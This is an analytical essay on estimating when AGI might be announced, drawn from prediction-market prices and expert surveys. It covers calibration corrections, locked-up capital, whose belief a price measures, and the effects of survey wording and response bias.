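Without a repair, the curve passes 50% before April 2028, drops below it by July and passes it again before the end of the year, so the series has no single median. After the repair, a straight line from July to the end of 2028 reaches 50% in mid-July. Averaging is only one way to make the repair, though. Raising the July price to match the April one would put the median before April 2028, while keeping the July price would put it in mid-August. These prices don't support a much more precise date than around the middle of 2028.

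Prices can also be compared across milestones when one includes the other. An AGI announcement by OpenAI would also satisfy the any-company contract, so that contract should never be the cheaper of the two. For the 2030 deadline, it was the more expensive on both dates, at 57% against about 44% in late March and 72% against 45% in June. Taken literally, these prices imply that the chance that a rival would announce AGI before 2030 but OpenAI would not rose from about 13% to 27%. Traders may have become more confident about Anthropic or Google, but volume was so low that one or two eager buyers would be enough to explain the change.

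A series can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. For example, if every price were ten points too high, the prices would still be in the right order.

### Whose belief the price measures

Even in a busy market with coherent prices, when a contract trades at 40 cents, the average trader's estimate of the probability may differ from 40%.

Suppose ten traders have $100 each. They are risk-neutral (they care only about their expected winnings), so each puts the full $100 on whichever side looks too cheap. Four give the event a 50% chance and six give it 10%. At a price of 40 cents, the four optimists buy 250 "yes" contracts each, or 1,000 in all. The six pessimists pay 60 cents per "no" contract and buy about 167 each, also 1,000 in all. Every "yes" has a matching "no", so the price stays at 40 cents, even though the traders' average belief is 26%.

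Now suppose the four optimists put the probability at 90% and the six pessimists put it at 35%. They place the same orders as before, so the price is still 40 cents, but their average belief is 57%. Risk-neutral traders stake everything even if they disagree only slightly with the price, so the price depends on how much money is on each side and not on how strongly anyone disagrees.

The economist Charles Manski made this objection in 2006. As Maresca summarises it, prices only partially identify the mean belief when traders are risk-neutral, take the price as given and hold different beliefs. The limits follow from the example. If beliefs are unrelated to budgets and the price is p, then a share p of the traders must be buying "yes" and a share 1 − p must be buying "no". The "yes" buyers' beliefs can lie anywhere between p and 1, and the "no" buyers' beliefs anywhere between 0 and p. The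 mean belief therefore lies between

p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²

and

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p².

The June price for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 45 cents, which means that traders' mean belief could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If we use the upper limit for the June prices for both 2028 and 2030, the average trader's cumulative probability of an announcement reaches 50% in January 2028. Using the lower limit and extrapolating at a constant hazard rate moves that date to autumn 2036.

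Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that the result depends on how traders feel about risk. They considered traders with log utility, for whom an extra dollar is worth less the more money they already have. Such a trader never bets everything. The number of "yes" contracts that the trader buys is

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price)),

and a negative number means buying "no". The trader's stake now grows with the size of the disagreement. Purchases of "yes" and "no" balance when the sum of wealth × (belief − price) over all the traders is zero, and this happens when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. With log utility and $100 each, the first group of ten traders would set a price of 26 cents and the second a price of 57 cents, the same as their average beliefs.

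Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume more realistic traders than Manski does. Manski's traders put their whole balance on a contract even if they think it is only one cent too cheap, which few people would do. His limits are best treated as a worst case because they depend on an unusual mix of beliefs. The upper limit, for example, requires every buyer of "yes" to be certain that the event will happen and every buyer of "no" to think the price almost exactly right.

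But even with log utility, the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by how much money each trader has. If the four optimists in the first group had $300 each instead of $100, the price would rise from 26 to about 37 cents, although nobody's opinion had changed. Different traders may also set the prices for 2028 and 2030, so the curve used to find a forecast date may connect the averages of different sets of people.

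A gap between the price and the average belief can also be an advantage if the people with the most money at stake know the most. The Information describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information, and reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model totaled nearly $10 million in one week. An employee who knew that OpenAI was planning to announce AGI could move Kalshi's price far from the average trader's belief and closer to the truth. Inside knowledge is more likely to help with a deadline a few months away than with one in 2030, because nobody at OpenAI knows yet what the company will announce then.

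Market prices have often been good estimates, whatever exactly they average. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa markets with 964 polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. On the eve of an election, its average error was 1.33 percentage points. Those contracts were on vote shares rather than the date of an event, and traders got a clear result within months. That record is much weaker evidence for the accuracy of a thinly traded contract on what a company will say by 2030, which may tie up traders' money for years.

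## Correcting long-dated prices for locked-up money

A trader who buys a contract on what OpenAI will announce before 2030 may not get the money back for years, and the interest lost while it is locked up affects the contract's price, unless the market pays interest. In 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months "no" traded at around 96 cents, which on the usual reading implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming, though few traders can have believed that. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that $1,000 spent on "no" at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but would have been locked up for most of the year. Short-term government debt paid about as much, so even a trader certain of the outcome had little reason to buy "no" and correct the price.

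### Why waiting pushes prices towards 50%

Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of happening within two years, and "yes" trades at 10 cents. A savings account pays 4% a year, or 8.2% over the two years.

A trader who knows the true chance is 5% can buy "no" for 90 cents and expect 95 cents back. That 5.6% gain is less than the savings account pays, so this trader stays out. An optimist who gives the milestone a 15% chance can buy "yes" for 10 cents and expect 15 cents back, a gain of 50%, and so buys. Both disagree with the price by 5 cents, but the first trader would have to lock up nine times as much money. The price can rise to about 12 cents before betting against the milestone beats the savings account.

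For a milestone with a 95% chance, the error is reversed. "Yes" is now the expensive side, so the people who would push its price up stay away, and the price stays too low. At 50 cents, both sides lock up the same amount, so the lock-up doesn't push the price in either direction.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) models this imbalance between the two sides. In the model, if savings earn 4%, traders who care only about returns won't bet against a two-year contract once "yes" falls below about 7.5 cents, even if they are certain the event won't happen, because the most they could win is less than the interest they would give up. For a contract that settles in three and a half years, the threshold is about 13 cents.

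Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe the traders who drop out. Suppose traders want their money to grow by a factor g before the contract settles. At a price of p, they buy "yes" only if

belief > p × g

and "no" only if

1 − belief > (1 − p) × g.

If g is 1.1 and the price is 80 cents, people who put the probability above 88% buy "yes", people who put it below 78% buy "no", and everyone in between doesn't trade. This range extends 8 points above the price but only 2 below it. If beliefs cluster around a single peak, the market usually loses more buyers of "yes" than buyers of "no", and the price drops. At 20 cents, the range is 12% to 22%, so the market usually loses more buyers of "no" and the price rises.

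### How far prices are off

Page and Clemen checked this using about 513,000 transactions from 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, a prediction market. Some events, such as the American presidential election, had tens of thousands of trades and others only a few dozen, so they drew ten trades at random from each group of related markets and compared the prices with what happened. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time and those at 80 cents paid off 87.4%, so the prices were 4.7 and 7.4 points too close to 50%. In politics, the same prices were off by 9.1 and 12.8 points. The distortion was worse for trades made more than 100 days before the contract expired.

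The largest recent study is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le measures the distortion with a calibration slope, a number fitted to past prices and outcomes. To correct a price p with a slope s, we turn the price into odds, raise the odds to the power s and turn them back into a probability:

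corrected probability = pˢ / (pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ)

A slope of 1 leaves every price unchanged. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so the formula moves them towards 0% or 100%. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme. For example, a price of 70 cents has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.32, the odds become 3.06, which is a probability of 75%.

On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 for trades more than a month before it. This average covers six categories of contract and four sizes of trade, and the categories differ a lot. These are the slopes for trades more than a month ahead:

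| Category | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Politics | 1.73 | 1.09 |
| Weather | 1.37 | no estimate |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Finance | 1.20 | no estimate |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | no estimate |

If the cost of waiting alone explained the slopes, they should be similar in every category, because a dollar locked up in an Oscars contract earns as little as one in an election contract.

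### How much of this comes from waiting

Ordinary interest is too small to explain slopes this high. At 4% a year, a contract with a 75% chance of paying off in six months should trade at about 73.5 cents. It would trade at 70 cents only if the money were locked up for 21 months. The gap was larger on Intrade, where the average market lasted 205 days. Traders there who paid 80 cents for an 87.4% chance earned an expected return of at least 17% a year.

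Some traders may demand that much. Page and Clemen suggest that a skilled trader who makes 2% per bet could make more than 10% with five quick bets, and gives that up by tying the money to one slow contract. They also tested a simple strategy on the later half of their data, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. It returned 9.55% on average, a gain that would disappear only if the trader's discount rate reached 25%.

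But prices can also be too close to 50% when there is hardly any waiting. Two days to a week before settlement, Kalshi's political contracts had a slope of 1.83. A week's interest on a dollar is less than a tenth of a cent, so lost interest can't be the cause. Le guesses that committed supporters of opposing candidates place large bets that cancel out. Burgi, Deng and Whelan find that modest disagreement and a small tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to reproduce the pattern on Kalshi. In theory, disagreement alone can produce it, as with the ten risk-neutral traders described earlier, whose average belief was 26% but whose price was 40 cents.

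Gebele and Matthes try to isolate the cost of waiting by looking at contracts about which there was little doubt left. They treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount factor:

price = probability × D

where D is 1 for a contract that settles immediately and gets smaller as the wait gets longer. The settlement discount is the part of a contract's shortfall below $1 that pays the holder for waiting. To estimate it, they took Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven daily readings in a row. Among those with the same time left, they looked at the very highest prices, where doubt should be smallest. A price of 98 cents six months before settlement, for instance, implies a return of 4.1% a year. Their estimates average between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how close to the very top they drew the line.

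Before adjustment, each extra 100 days of waiting added about 1.7 cents to the average gap between the payout and the price. Dividing prices by the estimated discount factor removed 48% to 88% of that increase. The correction worked about as well when the discount was estimated on four-fifths of the events and tested on the rest.

The best evidence that waiting causes this discount comes from Polymarket, which lets traders take part of their money out early on some questions with several possible winners. Suppose a trader holds "no" on two of three candidates, A and B. At most one of them can win, so at least one of the two contracts must pay. Polymarket lets the trader swap the pair for $1 in cash and a "yes" on C, which covers the case in which both would have paid. Near-certain prices on these questions stayed closer to $1 than on ordinary ones, and were mostly closer still when there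 were more possible winners. Doubt about the outcome wouldn't produce that ordering. The swap wouldn't work for contracts with successive deadlines, because more than one can pay. An announcement in 2026, for example, would make "before 2027", "before 2028" and "before 2030" all pay.

The 48% to 88% figure applies only to near-certain contracts, and Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply. Traders couldn't know in advance which markets those would be, so some of the apparent payment for waiting may have reflected ordinary doubt about the outcome. The adjustment also barely improved accuracy across a wider range of prices more than 180 days from settlement, lowering the Brier score from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

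Maresca instead simulated the traders. Each market had ten agents, all run on the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece. The event they traded on had a true probability of 5% or 95%. The agents weren't told which, but each was given the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years. Over the two years, money kept out of the market could earn a safe 8%, or an expected 20% in a riskier investment.

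The final price differed from the true probability by an average of 2.05 points in the four-day markets and 2.77 points in the two-year markets, so the longer wait added 0.72 points. The gap between the price and the agents' own average estimate grew by a similar amount, which suggests that they noticed the mispricing but did not trade to correct it. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to the same conditions predicted a bias of about 6 points.

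Maresca contrasts the simulated effect of 0.72 points with a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. The 10.9 looks like a slip, because in their text 10.9% is how often political contracts at 20 cents paid off. The Intrade errors were still far larger than the simulated one, which is to be expected because real prices contain every source of distortion at once, while the simulation changed only the wait and the interest. The agents also had good information and broadly agreed with each other, so few stubborn optimists held prices up. And Maresca had dropped the most cautious type of agent after early trials because they rarely traded, which probably made the effect of waiting look smaller. But even the 0.72 is uncertain, because the effect measured from the midpoint between bid and ask was 0.40 points and could have been chance.

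The wait for payment probably explains much of the gap between price and payout in contracts whose outcome everyone considers settled. It probably explains a smaller share of the price distortion in contracts on which traders really disagree, such as those on AGI.

### Interest on open positions

If locked-up money is the problem, an exchange can pay interest on it. Kalshi began doing so on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year on cash and open positions. By March 2026, the rate on its help page was 3.50%, subject to a minimum balance and to change at any time.

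Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a variable 4% yield, but only for selected markets. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge* describes these as political and geopolitical, such as the 2028 presidential race and the leadership of Russia and China. Traders holding AI contracts on Polymarket have therefore probably earned no yield, so Polymarket's long-dated prices may need more correction than Kalshi's.

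In Maresca's simulation, paying interest cut the accuracy lost to the longer wait from 0.72 points to 0.12, a reduction of 83%. The share of their wealth that agents held in the market rose from 17% to 62%, compared with about 75% in the four-day markets. But interest at the savings rate doesn't compensate a trader who would otherwise have bought shares. Interest is also calculated on the position's current value, so someone who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 earns interest on $250.

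Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if interest lowers the cost of waiting. Yet in all three categories that Le could compare, prices more than a month ahead were more compressed on Kalshi. Intrade also paid interest, on balances above $20,000, but its prices remained biased. The comparison between Kalshi and Polymarket is imperfect because the Kalshi data include trades from before it paid interest and the two platforms have different customers. Still, the evidence suggests that interest shrinks the discount on near-certain contracts but does little to reduce the larger distortion in other contracts.

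### Correcting the June 2026 prices

A slope of 1.32 lowers the June prices for an OpenAI announcement from 5% to about 2% for before 2027, from 29% to about 23% for before 2028, and from 45% to about 43% for before 2030.

We can then extrapolate the median as before, by assuming that the hazard rate stays at its 2028–2029 level. The corrected chances that OpenAI has still not made the announcement are 76.5% at the start of 2028 and 56.6% at the start of 2030. The hazard rate is therefore

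ln(0.765 / 0.566) / 2 ≈ 0.151 a year,

and the time from the start of 2030 to the median is

ln(0.566 / 0.50) / 0.151 ≈ 0.82 years.

The corrected median is late October 2030, only about a month later than the uncorrected one.

Nobody knows the right slope for this contract, so it is worth trying several of Le's:

| Slope | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Lower quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
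| 0.96 (Kalshi, entertainment) | 6% | 30% | 45% | late October 2027 | late September 2030 |
| 1 (no correction) | 5% | 29% | 45% | about 1 November 2027 | end of September 2030 |
| 1.09 (Polymarket, politics) | 4% | 27% | 45% | late November 2027 | early October 2030 |
| 1.32 (Kalshi, average) | 2% | 23% | 43% | late February 2028 | late October 2030 |
| 1.73 (Kalshi, politics) | 0.6% | 18% | 41% | mid-August 2028 | early December 2030 |

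The choice of slope moves the median by at most about ten weeks, but it moves the lower quartile by almost ten months and changes the chance of an announcement before 2027 by a factor of nine.

The correction raises the odds to a power, so it never moves a price of exactly 50%, where the odds are 1. The median in the table shifts only because it lies beyond the last contract and depends on the prices before it. At March prices, the contracts on an announcement by *any* company passed 50% in mid-July 2028, so the correction leaves their median unchanged.

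The further a price is from 50%, the more the correction changes the odds. With a slope of 1.32, the corrected curve reaches 25% at the date when the raw prices reach about 30%, and 75% when they reach about 70%. Reading quartiles straight off the raw prices therefore puts the lower one too early and the upper one too late. A price of 5 cents for an early deadline implies more than double the corrected chance that the milestone arrives by then, and a price of 95 cents for a late deadline implies more than double the corrected chance that it still hasn't happened.

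The correction is hardly worth making for a company that wants one planning date. But the difference between a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 50 chance should matter a good deal to a government office deciding whether to prepare for an announcement within six months.

### Where the correction can go wrong

The median is stable only if we assume that "yes" is not too expensive or too cheap across the board. Le's regression has an intercept to allow for such a bias, but the correction formula sets it to zero. Suppose traders enjoy betting that exciting things will happen, and the true intercept is −0.2, so that a price of 50 cents means a 45% chance. With the slope still at 1.32, the median for an OpenAI announcement moves to late July 2031, about ten months after the uncorrected date. A modest bias towards "yes" would move the median far more than any slope in the table does.

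Le also estimated the slope from rather different contracts. Le grouped together all trades made more than a month before settlement, and could compare prices with outcomes only for contracts that had settled by early 2026. The contract for an announcement before 2030 still had three and a half years to run in June. If a longer wait compresses prices more, this contract's prices could be more compressed than 1.32 suggests, although the interest Kalshi pays counteracts that. Le fitted the slope to prices between 5 and 95 cents, so the 5% for 2027 is at the bottom of that range.

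None of Le's categories is technology, and the comparison doesn't use the large leftover group that includes Polymarket's technology launches. An AGI announcement is similar to politics in that powerful people decide what to say and when, and it may also have something in common with entertainment. The slope could therefore be anywhere between 0.96 and 1.73, and 1.32 is a reasonable middle value but not a measurement.

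Dividing each price by the settlement discount, D, gives the wrong probabilities for contracts near 50 cents. A buyer of "yes" and a buyer of "no" together put up the $1 that one of them will receive, so the two prices have to add up to $1 however long the wait. In June, "yes" on an announcement before 2030 was 45 cents, so "no" was 55 cents. At 4% a year, D is about 0.87. Dividing both prices by D gives a 52% chance that the announcement comes before 2030 and a 63% chance that it doesn't, for a total of 115%.

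Correcting only one side doesn't help, because the answer depends on which side we pick. Correcting the "yes" price gives a 52% chance and a median before 2030, while correcting the "no" price gives 37% and a median well after 2030. The discount formula works for a contract at 96 cents because almost all the locked-up money is on one side. At 45 cents, the two sides lock up nearly equal amounts, so the wait discourages traders on both sides and mostly reduces trading, with little effect on the price.

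## Reading a date off expert surveys and forecasting platforms

People who answer a survey don't tie up any money, so their forecasts need no correction for lost interest. The wording of the question and the treatment of the answers matter far more. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers supports at least five dates for a 50% chance that machines can outdo people at everything:

| Question and treatment | 50% date |
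|---|---|
| Every task, respondents give years | 2040 |
| Every task, both kinds of answer combined | 2047 |
| Every task, respondents give probabilities | 2057 |
| Every task and every occupation combined | 2073 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) calculates the 2073 date from the survey's raw data. The other dates come from Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey.

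### From three answers to a curve

The curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three points is a gamma curve. It starts at 0% on the date of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Its shape, k, controls how slowly it starts, and its scale, θ, stretches it over more or fewer years. The probability that the milestone has happened within t years is the share of the area under

x^(k − 1) × e^(−x/θ)

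that lies between x = 0 and x = t.

To fit the curve, we look for the k and θ that give the smallest total squared gap between the curve and the three answers. Here are three attempts for an invented respondent, with the scale set each time so that the curve passes through 50% at 20 years:

| Within | Respondent's answer | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
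| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 years | 90% | 82% | 88% | 92% |

A shape of 1.5 is already close. Letting the scale vary too gives a best fit with a shape of about 1.6, which comes within one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% just before year 20.

Some answers don't fit any gamma curve. Suppose the same respondent had put the 90% chance 200 years away instead of 50. The best curve would still match the first two answers, but it would give more than 99.9% at 200 years. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match all three answers, and the fit counts a 10-point miss at the top the same as a 10-point miss in the middle. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data, where one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

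These errors hardly affect the group's date. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined curve barely moved. The gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it leaves no room for the possibility that the event never happens. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every job still gets a curve on which they eventually do.

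### Combining the curves

Grace and colleagues combine the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each year. The main alternative is to take the median instead, which gives a curve that reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' own 50% dates.

Three invented respondents show the difference:

| Within | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
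| 20 years | 80% | 30% | 1% | 37% | 30% |
| 30 years | 90% | 50% | 4% | 48% | 50% |
| 50 years | 98% | 75% | 19% | 64% | 75% |
| 80 years | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The two methods give similar dates, about 32 years for the average and 30 for the median, but the average has a wider quartile range, from 13 to 71 years compared with about 17 to 50. The average includes both the disagreement between the three people and each person's own doubt, so it suits a reader who has no idea which of them to believe. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, here Ben.

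In the 2023 survey, the averaged curves reach 50% somewhat earlier than the median respondent's date. Among people who gave years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% in 17. Among those who gave probabilities, the figures were 40 years and 34. The far end of the curve is much more sensitive to respondents with long timelines. By Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged curve for automating every occupation reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority of respondents give low probabilities even for dates centuries away.

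Averaging the years themselves would be useless. The mean time to a 50% chance was about 1,310 years for HLMI and 784,000 years for the automation of all occupations, while the medians were 20 and 70 years.

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, because it gives extreme views more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the second person says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The extra weight would be an advantage if people who say 0.1% have good reasons for it, but the method fails on this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% would make the group's result 0%.

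Adamczewski uses the median but has very little confidence that it is better than the average. Either is reasonable for the 50% date, as long as nobody compares one method's quartile range with the other's.

Metaculus members draw whole probability curves, so the platform doesn't need to fit them. Its median gives more weight to recent forecasts, so its date can change within days of a surprising result, while a survey's date is fixed once the respondents have answered. Its quartile range also probably leaves out some of the disagreement that the averaged curve in Grace and colleagues' survey includes.

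### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions, which ask how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half got fixed-year questions, which ask for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. A consistent person would draw the same curve either way. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for the first survey in the series, and Adamczewski gives them for 2023:

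| Survey and milestone | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within 10, 20, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, every task (HLMI) | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
| 2023, every task (HLMI) | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| 2016, every occupation | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% (50 years) |
| 2023, every occupation | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (50 years) |

In 2016, survey respondents who were asked to name a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. In 2023, the answers for HLMI differed by a factor of two depending on the wording, with a 10% chance in 5 or 10 years and a 50% chance in 20 or 40. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the gap can't come from one group being more optimistic to begin with.

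Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found no clear guidance in earlier research on which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the forecasts from the two wordings. In 2023 they still didn't know which was more accurate. Each wording has a weakness that should make us trust it less for certain purposes.

Fixed-probability questions work only if respondents expect the probability to reach 90% eventually. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the milestone is never reached has no year to give for 90% and may just enter a large number. Fixed-year questions allow for that view, but the latest year they cover may be too early to show a median. In 2023, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years. That answer doesn't show when the respondent expected the chance to reach 50%, so the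 median date is extrapolated from the gamma curve.

For this reason, fixed-probability answers are the better source for a median date, and fixed-year answers for the chance of a milestone by a particular deadline. A pension fund that wants to know how likely HLMI is by 2043 should start with the 30% that respondents gave when asked about 20 years, and treat the other group's 50% as a sign of how uncertain that figure is.

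Recent events give some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that AI experts had expected progress to be slower than it was. This shows that earlier dates have lately done better for AI, but not that people think more clearly when they name a year. For a technology that kept falling behind schedule, the same comparison would favour the fixed-year wording.

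Averaging the two wordings is defensible when a reader insists on one number, because both describe the same event and nobody knows which is better. But averaging reduces the error only if one wording's dates are too early and the other's are too late. If HLMI arrives in 2032, both 2040 and 2057 are too late, and the combined date of 2047 is further off than 2040. Writing "2040 or 2057, depending on the wording" would be more informative.

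### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much bigger effect. In 2016, the combined curves reached 50% probability after 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and after 122 years for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, they reached 50% after 24 years (2047) for HLMI and 93 years (2116) for full automation.

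These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining the tasks takes extra work. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't both be right if everyone understood the questions as written.

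Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. One is that only the HLMI question, which asked about tasks, told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference is probably too small to explain the gap. The averaged curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the curve for tasks is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to believe there is a roughly 60% chance that a catastrophe halts AI research before then.

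The preceding questions may explain the difference better. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a late date for the whole set. People who answer about "every task" may be picturing typical tasks and forgetting the ones that are hard to automate. If so, the later date reflects the definition more accurately.

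But the occupation question may also have misled respondents. In an early version of the paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that some may have thought about when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Others may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't.

The 2023 survey also provides a rough check. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, far closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for occupations. It isn't a forecast of HLMI, because it gives a date for a typical area of AI, while HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human-level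 performance. It also assumes constant progress, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Adamczewski treats the tasks and occupations questions as two wordings of one question and combines them with equal weight. The resulting median curve reaches a 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. One reason to combine them is that readers tend to use only one of the two dates. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI (tasks) date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

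That is a good argument against quoting 2047 alone, but a weaker one for quoting 2073. If respondents pictured different events, the combined curve describes neither of them. It also hides a split on the occupations question, where one large group of respondents has curves near 0% for 2080 and 2100, another has curves near 100%, and few fall in between. For someone planning for the automation of most office work, the survey's dates for individual occupations or tasks are more useful than either date for "everything".

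### Removing the "if" from a date

Some survey dates apply only if a condition holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel recognises AGI before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median becomes about 2057. The overall lower quartile is about 2042, between the conditional lower quartile of 2039 and the conditional median, because that is where the conditional curve reaches 0.25 / 0.8, or 31.25%. The overall upper quartile requires a conditional probability of 93.75%, but the last point the institute reports is 75% in 2065, so it is better to say "after 2065" than to guess.

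The result depends on the 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If that chance were 90%, the overall median would be about 2053, and if it were 70%, about 2063.

The calculation is only roughly right because it combines two medians. The 80% is the median of one set of answers and 2050 is the median of another, and the person in the middle of the first set may not be in the middle of the second. Take three invented panelists:

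| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Ella | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Farid | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 20%. If we swap Ella's and Farid's conditional answers, the overall figures become 85.5%, 40% and 8%, and multiplying the medians gives the correct 40%. This shortcut works when the people who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That is probably true of most of the institute's panel, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate. The institute could get the correct median by multiplying each panelist's own figures before taking the median.

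The HLMI date also depends on an assumption, that science suffers no major disruption, and Grace and colleagues didn't ask how likely that is to hold. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI, their own 50% date is the year the survey's curve reaches 55.6%. By Adamczewski's figures, the curve passes 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points reaches 55.6% in about 2059, but the curve probably gets there earlier because it is steeper at the start of that period.

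### Who answers

The response rate to these surveys was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which is normal for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with rates around 10% when more than 20,000 people were invited. A low rate matters only if the people who respond have different views from those who don't.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods reports that in 2023, women responded at 66% of the overall rate and people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else, so the survey's date is probably slightly too late as a measure of what AI researchers think. If 40% of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up only about 34% of respondents, and restoring the missing 6 points would make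 the date earlier by roughly 0.06 × 11 years, or eight months.

The regional gap was wider in 2016, when the averaged curve reached 50% in 30 years for people who had studied in Asia and in 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. A survey that asked the same questions but drew most of its respondents from one of these regions could have produced a very different date.

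A person's field seems to matter much less. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked other groups a nearly identical HLMI question and got median dates of 2065 from roboticists and 2061 from AI experts, compared with 2057 from the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. Seniority and citation count didn't predict people's dates in the 2016 survey either.

A more common worry is that AGI enthusiasts are more likely to respond. AI Impacts agrees that this is probably true of people who work on AI safety, although its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". But only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the group's probability of HLMI by that year only from 50% to 46%.

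Sceptics may also refuse to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them asked people to assume that HLMI will eventually be built. A tiny, informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% of nonrespondents might have had similar reasons. If these people expect HLMI much later than others do, or never, the survey's date is too early.

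AI researchers wouldn't be a neutral group even if everyone surveyed responded. People tend to enter a field because they think it will succeed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists for this reason. The effect could be strongest inside AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

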